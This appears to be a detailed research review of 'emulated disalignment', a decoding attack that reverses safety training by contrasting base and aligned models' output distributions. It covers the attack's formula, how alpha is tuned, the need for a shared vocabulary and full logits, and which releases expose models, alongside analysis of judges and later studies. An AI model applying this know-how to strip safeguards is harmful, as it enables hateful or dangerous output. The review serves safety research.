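The team attribute the rise in harmful responses to safe queries to hostile openings that the malicious instruction sometimes produces. The measured rates are consistent with this account. With the instruction alone, classifiers flagged between 3.5% and 12.8% of the base models' responses to safe queries, so the models mostly answered harmlessly despite the instruction. An aligned model gives hostile openings very little probability, so ED multiplies their weight and makes the model follow the malicious instruction more closely. Same-model contrast does the same to a lesser degree, raising the rate on safe queries from 12.8% to 36.1% for Alpaca and from 10.6% to 17.6% for Llama-2, but only from 3.5% to 3.9% for Mistral.

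A published sample shows the difference on a question about how turkey became the traditional food of Thanksgiving. Given the malicious instruction, the base model and the aligned model both give ordinary historical answers. ED produces a tirade against Americans, while same-model contrast produces one against turkeys, which neither classifier flagged.

### How much of the gain needed the aligned model?

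The argument that safety training backfires depends on how much the aligned model contributes. Same-model contrast alone produces part of the increase in harmful outputs over the prompted base model, and the rest of the increase roughly measures what the aligned model added. For Llama-2, for instance, same-model contrast raised the harmful rate by 6.7 points and ED raised it by 15.7, so the aligned model accounts for 9.0 points, or 57% of ED's increase.

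The corresponding share is 45% for Llama-1, 86% for Mistral and 33% for Alpaca, and almost exactly half over all four families. Alpaca, the only family in which ED doubled the harmful rate, got two-thirds of its gain without any aligned model. A plausible reason is that Alpaca had learned to follow instructions. Telling it to be malicious produces a quite different distribution from telling it to be harmless, so same-model contrast has a larger difference to amplify.

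Mistral's share is high because same-model contrast achieved almost nothing, raising the rate from 15.3% to 16.9%. The two instructions evidently made little difference to Mistral's base model. Its aligned model added about as many points as Beaver's did (10.1 in each case) and was the least safe of the four under a malicious instruction.

On harmful queries alone, the aligned model's share falls in every model family, to 75% for Mistral, 54% for Llama-2, 32% for Llama-1 and 16% for Alpaca. For Alpaca, ED's 62.2% is only slightly above the 59.0% from same-model contrast. The aligned model's shares would all change with a different α, and a better-tuned version of same-model contrast might come closer to ED's results.

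The team also tried to improve the baseline by giving the harmless side of same-model contrast five example exchanges with safe answers written by GPT-4. This helped only a little, and the harmful rate stayed well below ED's. In these tests, prompting a base model to be safe was a poor substitute for using a safety-trained model.

Prompting the malicious base model had a much larger effect. Given five examples of harmful answers, the model alone reached about the same harmful rate as ordinary ED, which requires an attacker to have two models but no examples. The team left Alpaca out of this experiment because, they say, it does not support prompting by example. The comparison is not entirely independent of ED, since the team took the harmful answers from ED's output with the Llama-2 pair. The examples also raised ED's harmful rate, putting it ahead of the base model again.

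### Where ED did not come first

ED had the highest rate of the four methods in 43 of the 48 subsets. All five exceptions are subsets of harmful queries scored by OpenAI's tool, three from ToxicChat and two from OpenAI's own collection. Same-model contrast had the highest rate in four of them, and the aligned Mistral model with the malicious instruction had the highest in the fifth.

For Alpaca on ToxicChat, same-model contrast led ED by a single point, which means little, but on OpenAI's queries it led by 16.5 points (76.8% to 60.3%). For Llama-1 on those queries, ED's 35.3% was lower than the 40.0% that the base model reached with the instruction alone. Overall, ED won 7 of the 12 comparisons on harmful queries by OpenAI's scores, and all 12 when Llama Guard scored the same queries.

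The two classifiers differ in how many responses they flag as well as in their rankings. On the harmful queries from Anthropic's collection, OpenAI's tool flagged 17.7% of the responses from the prompted Llama-2 base model, while Llama Guard flagged 44.7%. The average of the two rates doesn't measure harm as either classifier defines it.

### Stronger contrasts and larger models

The team repeated the tests on each model family with a series of α values. According to both classifiers, the harmful rate rose and then fell as α increased, a sign of over-optimisation, though the classifiers often disagreed about particular responses. Alpaca tolerated an α several times larger than the other base models did. The team thought this was because its instruction tuning gave ED a more robust starting point.

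The harmful rate falls because the text breaks down, not because the model becomes safer. This suggests that the classifiers do not simply flag anything abnormal, which is mildly reassuring. The drop also means that an attacker has to find a workable α for each pair, although the team got most of the effect with brief trial and error.

The team also ran the series on Llama-2 pairs with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The rate rose and then fell at every size as the strength of ED increased, so the effect is not limited to small models, at least in that family. The experiment did not include same-model contrast, so it doesn't show whether a larger aligned model contributes a larger or smaller share of the harm.

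### What the classifiers count as harmful

A flag from either classifier means that a response contains or promotes something a platform would not want to publish. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's system was trained to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, among other things. Those categories suit a company that moderates text at scale, but they are less useful for judging whether a model has helped someone do harm. For example, an insult in reply to a harmless question counts as harassment, while an accurate explanation of how to commit fraud contains no hate or violence.

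ED's malicious instruction makes this problem worse, because the hatred, violence and discrimination it specifies are much the same things that OpenAI's tool detects. A method that makes the base model follow the instruction more closely will almost inevitably score higher, whether or not the model is any more useful to a criminal. Llama Guard reduces the problem by taking the query into account. The team chose it partly so that repeating the same insult in reply to every query would not automatically count as harmful.

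Another study suggests that OpenAI's tool is a poor measure of how useful a response is for doing harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic judges with five people's ratings of 1,361 responses to forbidden requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's tool scored responses 0.16 too low on average. It was rarely wrong about responses that people had rated completely harmless, but its average error on those rated at least partly harmful was 0.76, so it must have passed most of them. The tool's ranking of attack methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo by effectiveness had a correlation of −0.10 with the human ranking, which amounts to no agreement.

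Lin and colleagues found something similar with the queries in ToxicChat. When OpenAI's tool flagged a query, it was right 84% of the time, but it caught only about one in nine of the toxic ones. Neither study used ED's output or tested Llama Guard, but they show that a tool can miss harmful text as well as flag harmless text. The tool may have missed some of ED's calm, practical answers and counted outbursts that were no use to anyone, so the harmful rate can't be treated as either an upper or a lower limit on useful harm.

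Results can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack, which translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, ranked first with a 96.0% success rate under a judge that only searched for refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when the judge was a language model following Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions. Many of the supposed successes on one model were just translations of the request back into English. Zhou and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this error, because neither of their classifiers treats a missing refusal as harm, but changing the judge still reversed ED's lead in five subsets.

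### What the queries and responses were like

Some of the queries labelled harmful are harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks what the model knows about abandoned buildings. The base model, the aligned model and same-model contrast all answer plainly. ED starts on topic, then drifts into remarks about race and sexual violence, which both classifiers flagged. The response is offensive, but it gives no help with wrongdoing, and the user had not asked for any.

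Such a query ended up in the harmful half because the labels reflect the workers' task. For the harmless portion of Anthropic's dataset, workers had to provoke a model into harmful responses, but were given no definition of harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) sorts the resulting prompts into ten groups. Most concern topics such as theft, drugs, violence or racist language, but one group, called "irrelevant", includes a question about whether time flows only forward. Every prompt counts equally, from a question about alphabet soup to a request about violent crime.

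ToxicChat's labels follow a different standard again. Four researchers marked queries as toxic if they contained undesired content or tried to trick the chatbot into producing it. An abusive query could therefore be labeled toxic without asking for anything dangerous. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues describe the queries from ToxicChat and OpenAI's collection as more nuanced than Anthropic's, with hidden or implicit intentions.

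The other published samples from these experiments resemble the answer about abandoned buildings. They consist largely of insults, sweeping claims about ethnic or religious groups, and hostile digressions. When a query asks for advice on harming someone, the advice is lurid and of little practical value. A few samples cannot establish what the thousands of other responses contained, but these are consistent with the instruction given to the base model. They also show how the harmful rate can be high even when responses contain very little dangerous information.

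Hateful text can still do harm. Someone could flood a forum with ED's output as it is, and a product that answered ordinary questions with such text would be unacceptable. But the usual worry about open-weight models is that they might help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. To help with those, an answer has to be relevant, specific and correct, and the main experiments measured none of these qualities.

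Souly and colleagues' scoring method comes closer to doing so. A refusal scores zero. Any other response gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, so an evasive or garbled answer also scores near zero. They also found that attacks which made aligned models more willing to answer tended to make the answers worse. The prompts that were best at overcoming refusals lowered the quality of answers from Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and lowered GPT-4o's scores on a general knowledge test. Those attacks all rewrite the prompt, which ED does not, so the result may not apply to ED. But ED degrades text in a different way, starting at a lower α for base models that have not learned to follow instructions.

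The harmful rate also describes a single attempt, but someone running the models can try repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues asked the aligned Llama-2 model 50 harmful questions 100 times each, with no attack. The stricter judge found at least one successful response for half of the questions, although the outputs included incoherent and unrelated text. Repetition is far more effective with a base model. The prompted Llama-2 base model gave flagged responses to 21.3% of queries on average. If every query had that same chance, ten attempts would produce at least one flagged response 91% of the time, compared with 99% at ED's rate of 37.0%. Real queries differ in difficulty, so both figures are too high, but the gap between the methods narrows quickly with repeated attempts. ED's value to a patient attacker would then depend mainly on whether its best answers are better than the base model's.

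## Does stronger safety training make the reversed model more harmful?

The title of the ED paper warns that safety alignment "may backfire". The main experiments support this in a weak sense, since the aligned models supplied about half of ED's gain. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm an attacker can do by reversing it. Their controlled experiment supports this stronger claim over most of the range they tested, but it uses a poor measure of harm and varies only one of the things that "more effort" could mean.

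### The argument for backfire

ED multiplies a response's weight by a factor that grows with how far safety training lowered its probability. Stronger training against harmful responses lowers their probability further, so ED raises their weight more at the same α.

West and Aydin (2024) make a general version of the argument in *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They reason that training sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad, and that an adversary can invert this distinction more easily once training has separated it from everything else the model does. On their account, a clean difference helps the adversary even if it is small. Their opinion article sketches three kinds of attack but measures none. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that, across 30 open models, those that judged safety more accurately were more vulnerable to one attack, though that attack works through the prompt.

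The mathematics behind ED supports a narrower claim. Let r be a fixed safety reward and s the strength with which training pursues it, relative to the penalty for moving away from the base model. If training reaches its optimum, the ideal ED distribution is

π_ED(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(−α × s × r(x, y))

The result of ED depends on α and the training strength s only through their product. Suppose training at strength 1 makes a harmful response ten times less likely relative to a safe one, and training at strength 2 makes it 100 times less likely. ED with α = 2 on the first model gives the same result as ED with α = 1 on the second. An attacker who can choose α can therefore get the same result from either model, using a smaller α for the safer one.

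If stronger training does raise the maximum harm, it must be because of how real models differ from the ideal. For example, weak training might leave only a weak, noisy signal of what people prefer, and a large α would amplify the noise as well as the signal.

### The reward-strength experiment

Zhou and colleagues trained their own models on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset so that they could vary the strength of alignment while keeping other things fixed. They first fine-tuned a base model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, which taught it the conversation format without favouring either kind of response. They then used DPO to train seven aligned models from this one, at strengths of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They also trained seven directly disaligned models by reversing the sign of the reward, which in DPO means swapping the preferred and rejected responses. They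 applied ED to each aligned model at five values of α from 1/4 to 4, giving 35 combinations that needed no further training.

All the models then answered the provocative queries from the harmless portion of the dataset, and a separately trained reward model scored the answers for safety. The base models received a malicious instruction in the main experiments. The team describe none here, so this experiment appears to test the reversal of safety training without that help.

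As safety training grew stronger, the aligned models became safer and their ED counterparts became more harmful. Values of α above 1 widened the gap. This pattern did not hold at the highest strengths, where ED performed much worse than direct disalignment and a larger α made its performance worse. With the most strongly aligned models, ED generally worked only with a small α.

That last result is roughly what the product rule predicts. An α of 4 applied to a model trained at strength 8 corresponds to training against the reward at strength 32, far beyond any model the team trained directly. The rule also implies that much of the backfire effect comes from holding α fixed while the strength rises. To show that safer models have greater potential for harm, one would have to compare the aligned models, each at the α that makes its reversed version most harmful.

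The published error bars cover five sampling runs. The team trained only one model for each strength, so the bars do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### ED against direct disalignment

The fairest comparison between the two methods is at α = 1, where they should produce the same distribution under the exact theory. Even there, ED was more harmful than direct disalignment over most of the range. This surprised the team because ED only approximates the result that direct training optimizes for.

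Direct training is also an approximation, and the trained models may not have reached the optimum. The team made three passes over the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. ED's lead shows that it can compete with this kind of training run, but a longer or better-tuned run might have matched it.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that ED fails at high strengths because of its token-by-token shortcut. They suggest that making a model thoroughly harmful requires changes coordinated over a whole response, which ED cannot make one token at a time. This fits the theory, since the factor that ED omits grows as the two models diverge. However, they did not test the explanation by sampling from the exact distribution, and over-optimisation could explain at least part of the failure.

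The paper includes replies from both methods to one query, about starting a gang. At strength 8, ED's reply is only a question about what kind of gang the user has in mind, while the directly disaligned model's reply is long. Their safety scores were −1.44 and −3.45, respectively, where lower means more harmful. ED's replies at this strength were brief, which limited how much harm they could contain. On this query, the directly disaligned model had the more harmful score at five of the seven strengths, but one reply per strength is weak evidence about the averages.

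### What the safety score measured

The reward model that scored the answers started from the same fine-tuned base model as the others, and the team trained it on the same comparisons they used for DPO. ED minimises an implicit reward learned from those comparisons, so it should also lower the score from a second reward model trained on them, at least until the text becomes incoherent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the arithmetic works on real models, but weaker evidence that the reversed models would do more harm outside the experiment.

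For example, ED's reply to the gang query that only asked whether the user meant a mafia scored −1.83, making it more "harmful" than the question at strength 8. Neither reply would help anyone commit a crime. The team did not report scores from OpenAI's moderation tool or Llama Guard for this experiment, and either would have been a more independent check.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to audit 49,388 single-turn comparisons from the dataset. It classed 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, and only 8.0% of the pairs as having a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. In one pair, people had rejected a refusal to give out a politician's home address. Many of these labels record helpfulness, which is a legitimate thing to train for, and Zhou and colleagues also trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness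 comparisons together. Their "safety" reward must therefore have included a good deal of helpfulness, and ED probably reversed some of that helpfulness training too.

The experiment also doesn't test other ways of improving safety. The team raised the weight of one reward, on one dataset, with one training method. Developers who put more effort into safety might instead collect better examples, cover more kinds of harm or filter the pre-training data. These changes would not necessarily move the aligned model further from its base, as a larger reward weight does.

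### Do safer released models give ED more to work with?

The team's experiment with mixed pairs is a rough check using models that other people had trained. It combined three base models with three aligned ones, keeping α fixed. The table gives harmful rates in percent, averaged over the same queries and classifiers as in the main experiments. The second column shows how safe each aligned model was alone when given the malicious instruction.

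| Aligned model | Alone | ED with Llama-1 base | ED with Llama-2 base | ED with Alpaca base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | 2.1 | 33.5 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| Vicuna | 5.5 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Beaver | 9.0 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 47.0 |

With the Llama-1 and Llama-2 base models, safer aligned models gave more harmful results, as the backfire claim predicts. But the harmful rate with the safety-optimised Llama-2 chat model was only 1.5 and 0.9 points higher than with Vicuna. With Alpaca as the base model, Beaver gave the highest rate despite being the least safe of the three aligned models, probably because it was trained from Alpaca. Being trained from the base model seems to matter at least as much as how safe the aligned model is.

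The main experiments do not show the predicted order either. Llama-2's chat version, by far the safest of the four aligned models, increased harmfulness over same-model contrast slightly less than the aligned versions of Mistral and Alpaca did. These comparisons mix different base models and values of α, so they are weak evidence against the claim, but they don't support it.

Results for other attacks are also mixed. *TamperBench* (2026), which measures how harmful models become after fine-tuning and other tampering, found that instruction-tuned Llama models ended up more harmful than their base versions, but found the opposite in another model family.

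### A larger change is not the same as a safer model

Some aligned models are safe without having moved far from their base, although the backfire argument treats that distance as a measure of safety. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 200 harmful requests. The Qwen base model already refused 97.5% of them, so later training could add very little. Instruction tuning raised the refusal rate from 47.5% to 96.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.5% to 85.5% for Ministral-3-8B. Ministral gained the most but still refused the fewest requests of the three after training.

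A Qwen-like pair should be harder to attack with ED, if only because the attack starts from a base model that usually refuses. Both models share the safety learned in pre-training, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a malicious instruction could change how the base model behaves.

Training can also change a model a lot without making it safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and concluded that post-training may systematically degrade safety. Much of the change can be in style. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, the tokens that most often had a higher probability under a Llama base model than under an aligned version were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words, even in harmful contexts. ED would raise the probability of all these tokens.

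However, the difference does contain a safety signal. When the same researchers used it as a safeguard during sampling, the success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2% for an attack that starts the model's response with a few harmful words.

### What deeper alignment would mean for ED

Safety training has mostly changed the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example responses do not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) gives recent evidence that the effect is concentrated in the opening. Its method mixes an aligned model's predictions into those of a less safe model. On one benchmark, mixing for three steps raised the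 refusal rate by 62.3 percentage points. On a combined test, going beyond six steps added only about 3.9 points.

Qi and colleagues strengthened the safety training of Llama-2's chat version with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. The model then diverged much more from the base model at later token positions. Attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The model also better resisted attacks that add an optimised string to the prompt and attacks that vary the sampling settings.

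Kumar and colleagues measured how the depth of safety training affects the quantity that ED multiplies by α, which is the base model's log-probability for a token minus the aligned model's. They started from models that other people had modified to remove refusals, then compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages and presents easier examples first. On unsafe responses, the staged version raised the average difference at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. This means a typical unsafe token was about 27 times less likely than before safety training with ordinary DPO, and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged version. The staged version also reduced harmful responses on three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%.

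Such a model would not necessarily be far more dangerous when reversed, contrary to the backfire argument, because ED responds only to differences between candidate tokens. Suppose that, midway through a harmful answer, the base model gives two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%. A deeply aligned model breaks off to refuse 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% between the same continuations in the same ratio. Both are now 100 times less likely, so ED at α = 1 multiplies both base probabilities by 100. This shared factor cancels when the results are scaled to add up to one, which gives 60% and 40% again.

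This kind of depth would give ED almost nothing to reverse, since a base model that has begun a harmful answer seldom stops to refuse anyway. ED would gain more if the training made some harmful continuations much less likely than others. But its output could also become garbled instead of more harmful, because training does little to keep the relative probabilities of very unlikely tokens sensible, and ED would amplify the errors. These predictions are inferences from the formula, and neither Qi and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues ran ED on their deepened models. The closest test is in *JULI* (2025), where a different attack on output probabilities still succeeded against a deeply aligned Llama-2 chat model.

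## Does the attack work on later models and under stricter tests?

Most later measurements of ED come from researchers who used it as a baseline for their own methods. On newer pairs of models, ED usually raised the harmful rate far above that of the aligned model, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the model and the judge. One strict judge rated a Mistral model's answers as less harmful with ED than with no attack.

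Zhou and colleagues compared ED with a base model told to be malicious, while these later studies compare it with an aligned model that nobody has attacked. The later comparison is standard in jailbreak research, but it is more favorable to ED, which starts from a base model that usually complies with harmful requests anyway. An increase in harmful output over the aligned model therefore shows that someone with both models can get harmful text, but not how much contrasting them contributed.

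People who propose a new method have little reason to tune the ones they compare it with, so their figures may understate what ED can do.

### Three newer models

*From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) tested ED on three aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four benchmarks of harmful requests and four automatic judges. The table gives the average harmful rates in percent.

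| Aligned model | No attack | ED | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.15 | 48.68 | +46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.69 | 31.37 | +26.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.76 | 28.67 | +1.9 |

The backfire argument predicts this order. Llama was the safest model before the attack and the most harmful under it, while Mistral, which already gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests, hardly changed. But the three models come from different developers and have different base models and training data, so the pattern could have other causes.

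Qwen's base model is one possible explanation. The Qwen base model in an earlier test refused nearly all harmful requests, though the Qwen2.5-7B one may not. Qwen models have also resisted other attacks better than Llama models. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026), which also reverses a safety objective during text generation, reports success rates of 85.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% on Qwen2.5-14B. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) found Qwen-2.5 more resistant than Llama-3.1 to an attack on the model's internal activations. It attributes this to Qwen starting to process harmful requests differently from other requests around the middle of the network, while Llama does so only in the last layers. That explanation does not directly apply to ED, which uses only the final output.

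Chae and colleagues used the same contrast strength for all three models, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose one for each model family. The shared setting may well have been too strong for one of the newer models or too weak for another. The results therefore show how well ED works without tuning, and an attacker who tuned it for each model might do better, particularly on Mistral.

### How the judge changes the verdict

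One of the four judges was StrongREJECT, the scoring method by Souly and colleagues that gives credit only for specific and convincing answers. By that measure, ED scored below the unmodified Mistral model on all four benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, ED scored 19 and the unmodified model scored 44.

The average over all four judges still rose slightly for Mistral, so the other three, taken together, must have rated ED's answers as more harmful than the unmodified model's. A researcher using only those three would conclude that ED makes Mistral a little more dangerous, while one using only StrongREJECT would conclude that a criminal does better by simply asking the unmodified model. Both results could be accurate, since a response can be more offensive and less useful at the same time.

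Chae and colleagues remark that ED's text is often truncated or ungrammatical, which would explain a low score for usefulness. This looks like over-optimisation.

The contrast can cut a response short by favouring the token that ends it, even when the two models' probabilities for that token differ little in absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the middle of an answer the base model gives this token a 1% chance, while the aligned model, which has learned to finish its answers, gives it 0.01%. At α = 1 the token's weight is 0.01²/0.0001, or 1, and the weight of everything else is about 0.98, so the response has about an even chance of stopping there. Chae and colleagues did not trace the truncation to this cause.

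An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on one category in the judge's instructions. *Silencing the Guardrails* (Xing, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 64.0% success rate for ED on the aligned Llama-2-7B, counting both successes and partial successes. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, sorted responses into success, partial success and failure. Success required specific, usable harmful content. Partial success included incoherent text and answers that offered only general or safe information.

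The paper doesn't report full successes separately for ED, but it does for unmodified models. With no attack, Mistral "succeeded" on 80% of requests, but fully on only 16%. A measure that counts an unmodified model as jailbroken on four out of five requests is a poor way to judge an attack, especially one known for producing broken text.

There is a further doubt about whether this experiment tested ED in its original form. The formula that Xing and colleagues print is

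softmax[z_base − αz_align]

where the original has (1 + α)z_base. With α = 0.5, the printed version is the same as ordinary ED at a strength of 1 with every logit halved. Halving the logits flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often and the text should be worse. With α at 1 or above, the printed formula does not correspond to any strength of ED. It may be only a slip in the write-up, but the 64.0% is weak evidence either way.

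Judges that look for harm directly also make mistakes. *The Geometry of Refusal* reports that Llama Guard often flags responses that open by agreeing and then refuse. To choose a better judge, its researchers compared three language models against 100 human-checked labels and took the one that agreed best. The original ED experiments also used Llama Guard, but this error probably did not favour ED. Because ED makes refusals rare, the error would be more likely to inflate the scores of the methods ED was compared with.

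### Five more pairs, including a mixture-of-experts model

In *CNT*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable independent results, which are also among the most recent. They tested ED on five models with 3 to 16 billion parameters. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't", measured the harmful rate with a small classifier trained on hand-labelled responses, and used HarmBench, a standard test that also considers whether a response is relevant to the request. The table gives the change from the unmodified aligned model, in percentage points.

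| Model | Refusal rate | Harmful rate | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −98.7 | +86.0 | +78.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −97.3 | +83.0 | +73.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −84.7 | +79.0 | +70.0 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | −66.3 | +62.7 | +61.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | −59.0 | +45.0 | +30.3 |
| Average | −81.2 | +71.1 | +62.7 |

ED ranked second of the four methods in the study on both average harmful rate and HarmBench, behind the method Zhao and colleagues proposed. On Llama-3.2-3B, ED beat that method too.

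These rises are much larger than the ones Chae and colleagues found, even though Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related. The two studies used different requests and judges, and may have set up ED differently, so it is hard to say what explains the gap. Because the results differ so much, neither figure can be taken as the effect of ED on Llama models in general.

Other experiments in the paper imply the starting rates for two of the five models, so their final rates can be estimated from the changes. The unmodified Llama-3-8B refused nearly everything, and its HarmBench score rose from about 0.3% to roughly 79% under ED. Mistral-Nemo's score rose from 17% to about 47%. Mistral-Nemo still refused about 15% of requests under ED, so at least 38% of its responses were neither refusals nor successes by HarmBench's standard. For Llama-3-8B, the share was about 20%. Some of these responses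 may have been garbled or off topic, and others harmless answers. Counting refusals therefore overstates what an attacker gains, especially for Mistral-Nemo.

The choice of measure also affects how ED compares with other attacks. On Yi-1.5-6B, ED removed more refusals than the other three methods but had the smallest rise on HarmBench, where the methods differed by only a few points.

ED has had its weakest results on Mistral models in three studies, including the original, where the Mistral pair had the lowest harmful rate under ED. A plausible reason is that these models had light safety training. If an aligned model already answers many harmful requests, less of its difference from the base model concerns safety, so reversing that difference mostly damages other things, such as fluency.

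DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token is routed through only some parts of the network. Many of the largest open-weight models have this design. ED needs only the two output distributions, so the design doesn't change its calculation, and the attack worked about as well here as on the Llama models. Zhao and colleagues could not run one of the other methods on this model because that method relies on recording internal activations in a fixed layout.

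### Attack outputs as safety-training data

Chae and colleagues developed an attack mainly to generate data for safety training. DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. In safety training, the rejected response should be harmful. An aligned model will usually refuse to write such a response, but an attack can produce one. The team compared its attack's output with ED's as training material.

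| Training data | Alpaca | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.14 | 35.35 |
| From the team's own attack | 7.63 | 16.88 |
| From ED | 10.50 | 41.20 |

The figures are harmful rates in percent after training, so lower is better. Training on data from the team's own attack cut the rate by about four-fifths for Alpaca and half for Mistral, and left general ability unchanged. ED's data worked almost as well on Alpaca but made Mistral more harmful than before.

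Broken text may again be the reason. DPO teaches a model to distinguish preferred from rejected responses by whatever differs between them. If the rejected response is harmful but well written, that difference is harm, but if it is ungrammatical or stops halfway, the model can learn to prefer complete sentences, which it already writes, and learn little about safety. This would explain the Mistral result but not the Alpaca one, since ED's examples clearly taught Alpaca something. Chae and colleagues trained only two models, so the difference might not hold for others.

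The experiment uses the attack to improve safety, which gives a practical reason to care about the quality of the text as well as the harmful rate. However, it does not defend against ED, because the training changes the aligned model, while someone using ED starts from the unchanged base model.

### What nobody seems to have tested

The newest models with published ED results date from September 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested models up to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, but the independent tests stop at 15.7 billion. There seems to be no published test of ED on a larger model than Llama-2 70B, although researchers have studied other ways of removing safety training at that scale. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that a different method sharply reduced refusals in a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Sometimes ED can't be tested because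 the base model is not available. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) covers five sizes of Qwen3, and found public base versions of all except the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

There also seems to be no published test of ED on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Other methods have had some success with them, including one in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) that made both ordinary and reasoning models more helpful to attackers. ED may be less suited to reasoning models because they differ from their base models in how they work through problems as well as in what they refuse, and ED would reverse both differences. The resulting model might comply but reason badly, which matters most for the difficult requests where a reasoning model would be worth attacking.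 Errors from the token-by-token shortcut would also build up over thousands of tokens instead of a few hundred.

On the other hand, a capable base model might write better text under ED than the models of 2023 and 2024 did. Alpaca tolerated a strong contrast, which suggests that a base model that already follows instructions is less likely to produce broken text. Developers now include more instructions and worked solutions in pre-training, which could help ED in the same way. Testing ED on a recent base model and its aligned version would settle this fairly easily.

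Such a test would need to check whether the answers are correct. Zhao and colleagues measured general knowledge for the other methods but left ED out, reasoning that it does not edit the model. Yet ED changes every token that the attacker reads, so it can introduce factual errors just as an edit can. StrongREJECT comes closest to measuring correctness, but it rates how convincing an answer is, so a fluent answer with factual errors can still score well.

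## Which releases expose a model to this attack?

An attacker can run emulated disalignment on any base model and aligned model that share a vocabulary, as long as the attacker can see both models' full output distributions. The two models can come from different developers, so a company cannot fully control its exposure through its own releases. Withholding the base model protects a company better than withholding the aligned one, although outsiders have already approximated one unreleased base model.

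### What ED needs from the two models

ED computes (1 + α)z_base − αz_align for every token in the vocabulary, so it needs both models' scores for each token. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not need the weights. A server that returned complete distributions would be enough if it also let the caller supply the response so far, because both models must predict the next token of the same text. In practice, complete distributions are mostly available to people who run a model themselves, so the attack usually requires open weights.

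As in proxy-tuning, the models must also share a vocabulary. If one splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn" and the other splits it into "uni" and "corn", the second may have no score to subtract for "unic". Token number 5,000 must also represent the same piece of text in both models, so two vocabularies of equal size can still be incompatible. An aligned model normally shares its base model's vocabulary, because developers keep it when they train one from the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a search method might get around mismatched vocabularies, but they did not test one.

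### Pairs from different developers

In one of the original four pairs, Llama-1 and Vicuna, the two models came from different developers. Zhou and colleagues could also mix models across families, because Llama-2 has the same vocabulary as Llama-1 and its descendants, including Alpaca and Beaver.

In that experiment, which fixed α at 0.6, replacing Vicuna with Llama-2's chat version raised the Llama-1 base model's harmful rate by 1.5 points, and replacing Beaver with it lowered Alpaca's by 0.8 points. For both base models, OpenAI's classifier gave higher rates with Llama-2's chat version, while Llama Guard gave higher rates with the original partner. Llama-2's chat version was therefore about as useful to the attacker as the original partners.

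All six mixed pairs had higher harmful rates than the base model with a malicious instruction alone, by 5 to 20 percentage points. Combining Llama-1 with Beaver gave the smallest increase, to 24.7%. Llama-1 had reached 26.4% in same-model contrast, which uses no aligned model, so a poorly matched aligned model may help an attacker less than a second prompt would.

The algebra suggests why the match matters. For the Llama-1 base model and Llama-2's chat version, the difference that ED reverses has two parts:

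log π_chat2 − log π_base1 = (log π_chat2 − log π_base2) + (log π_base2 − log π_base1)

The first bracket is the effect of Llama-2's post-training. The second is the difference between the two base models, which should be small when they were trained on similar text. This difference has little to do with safety, and reversing it mostly adds noise. Every model in this experiment was a Meta base model or derived from one, so the results do not show how well ED would work with base models that two companies had trained independently.

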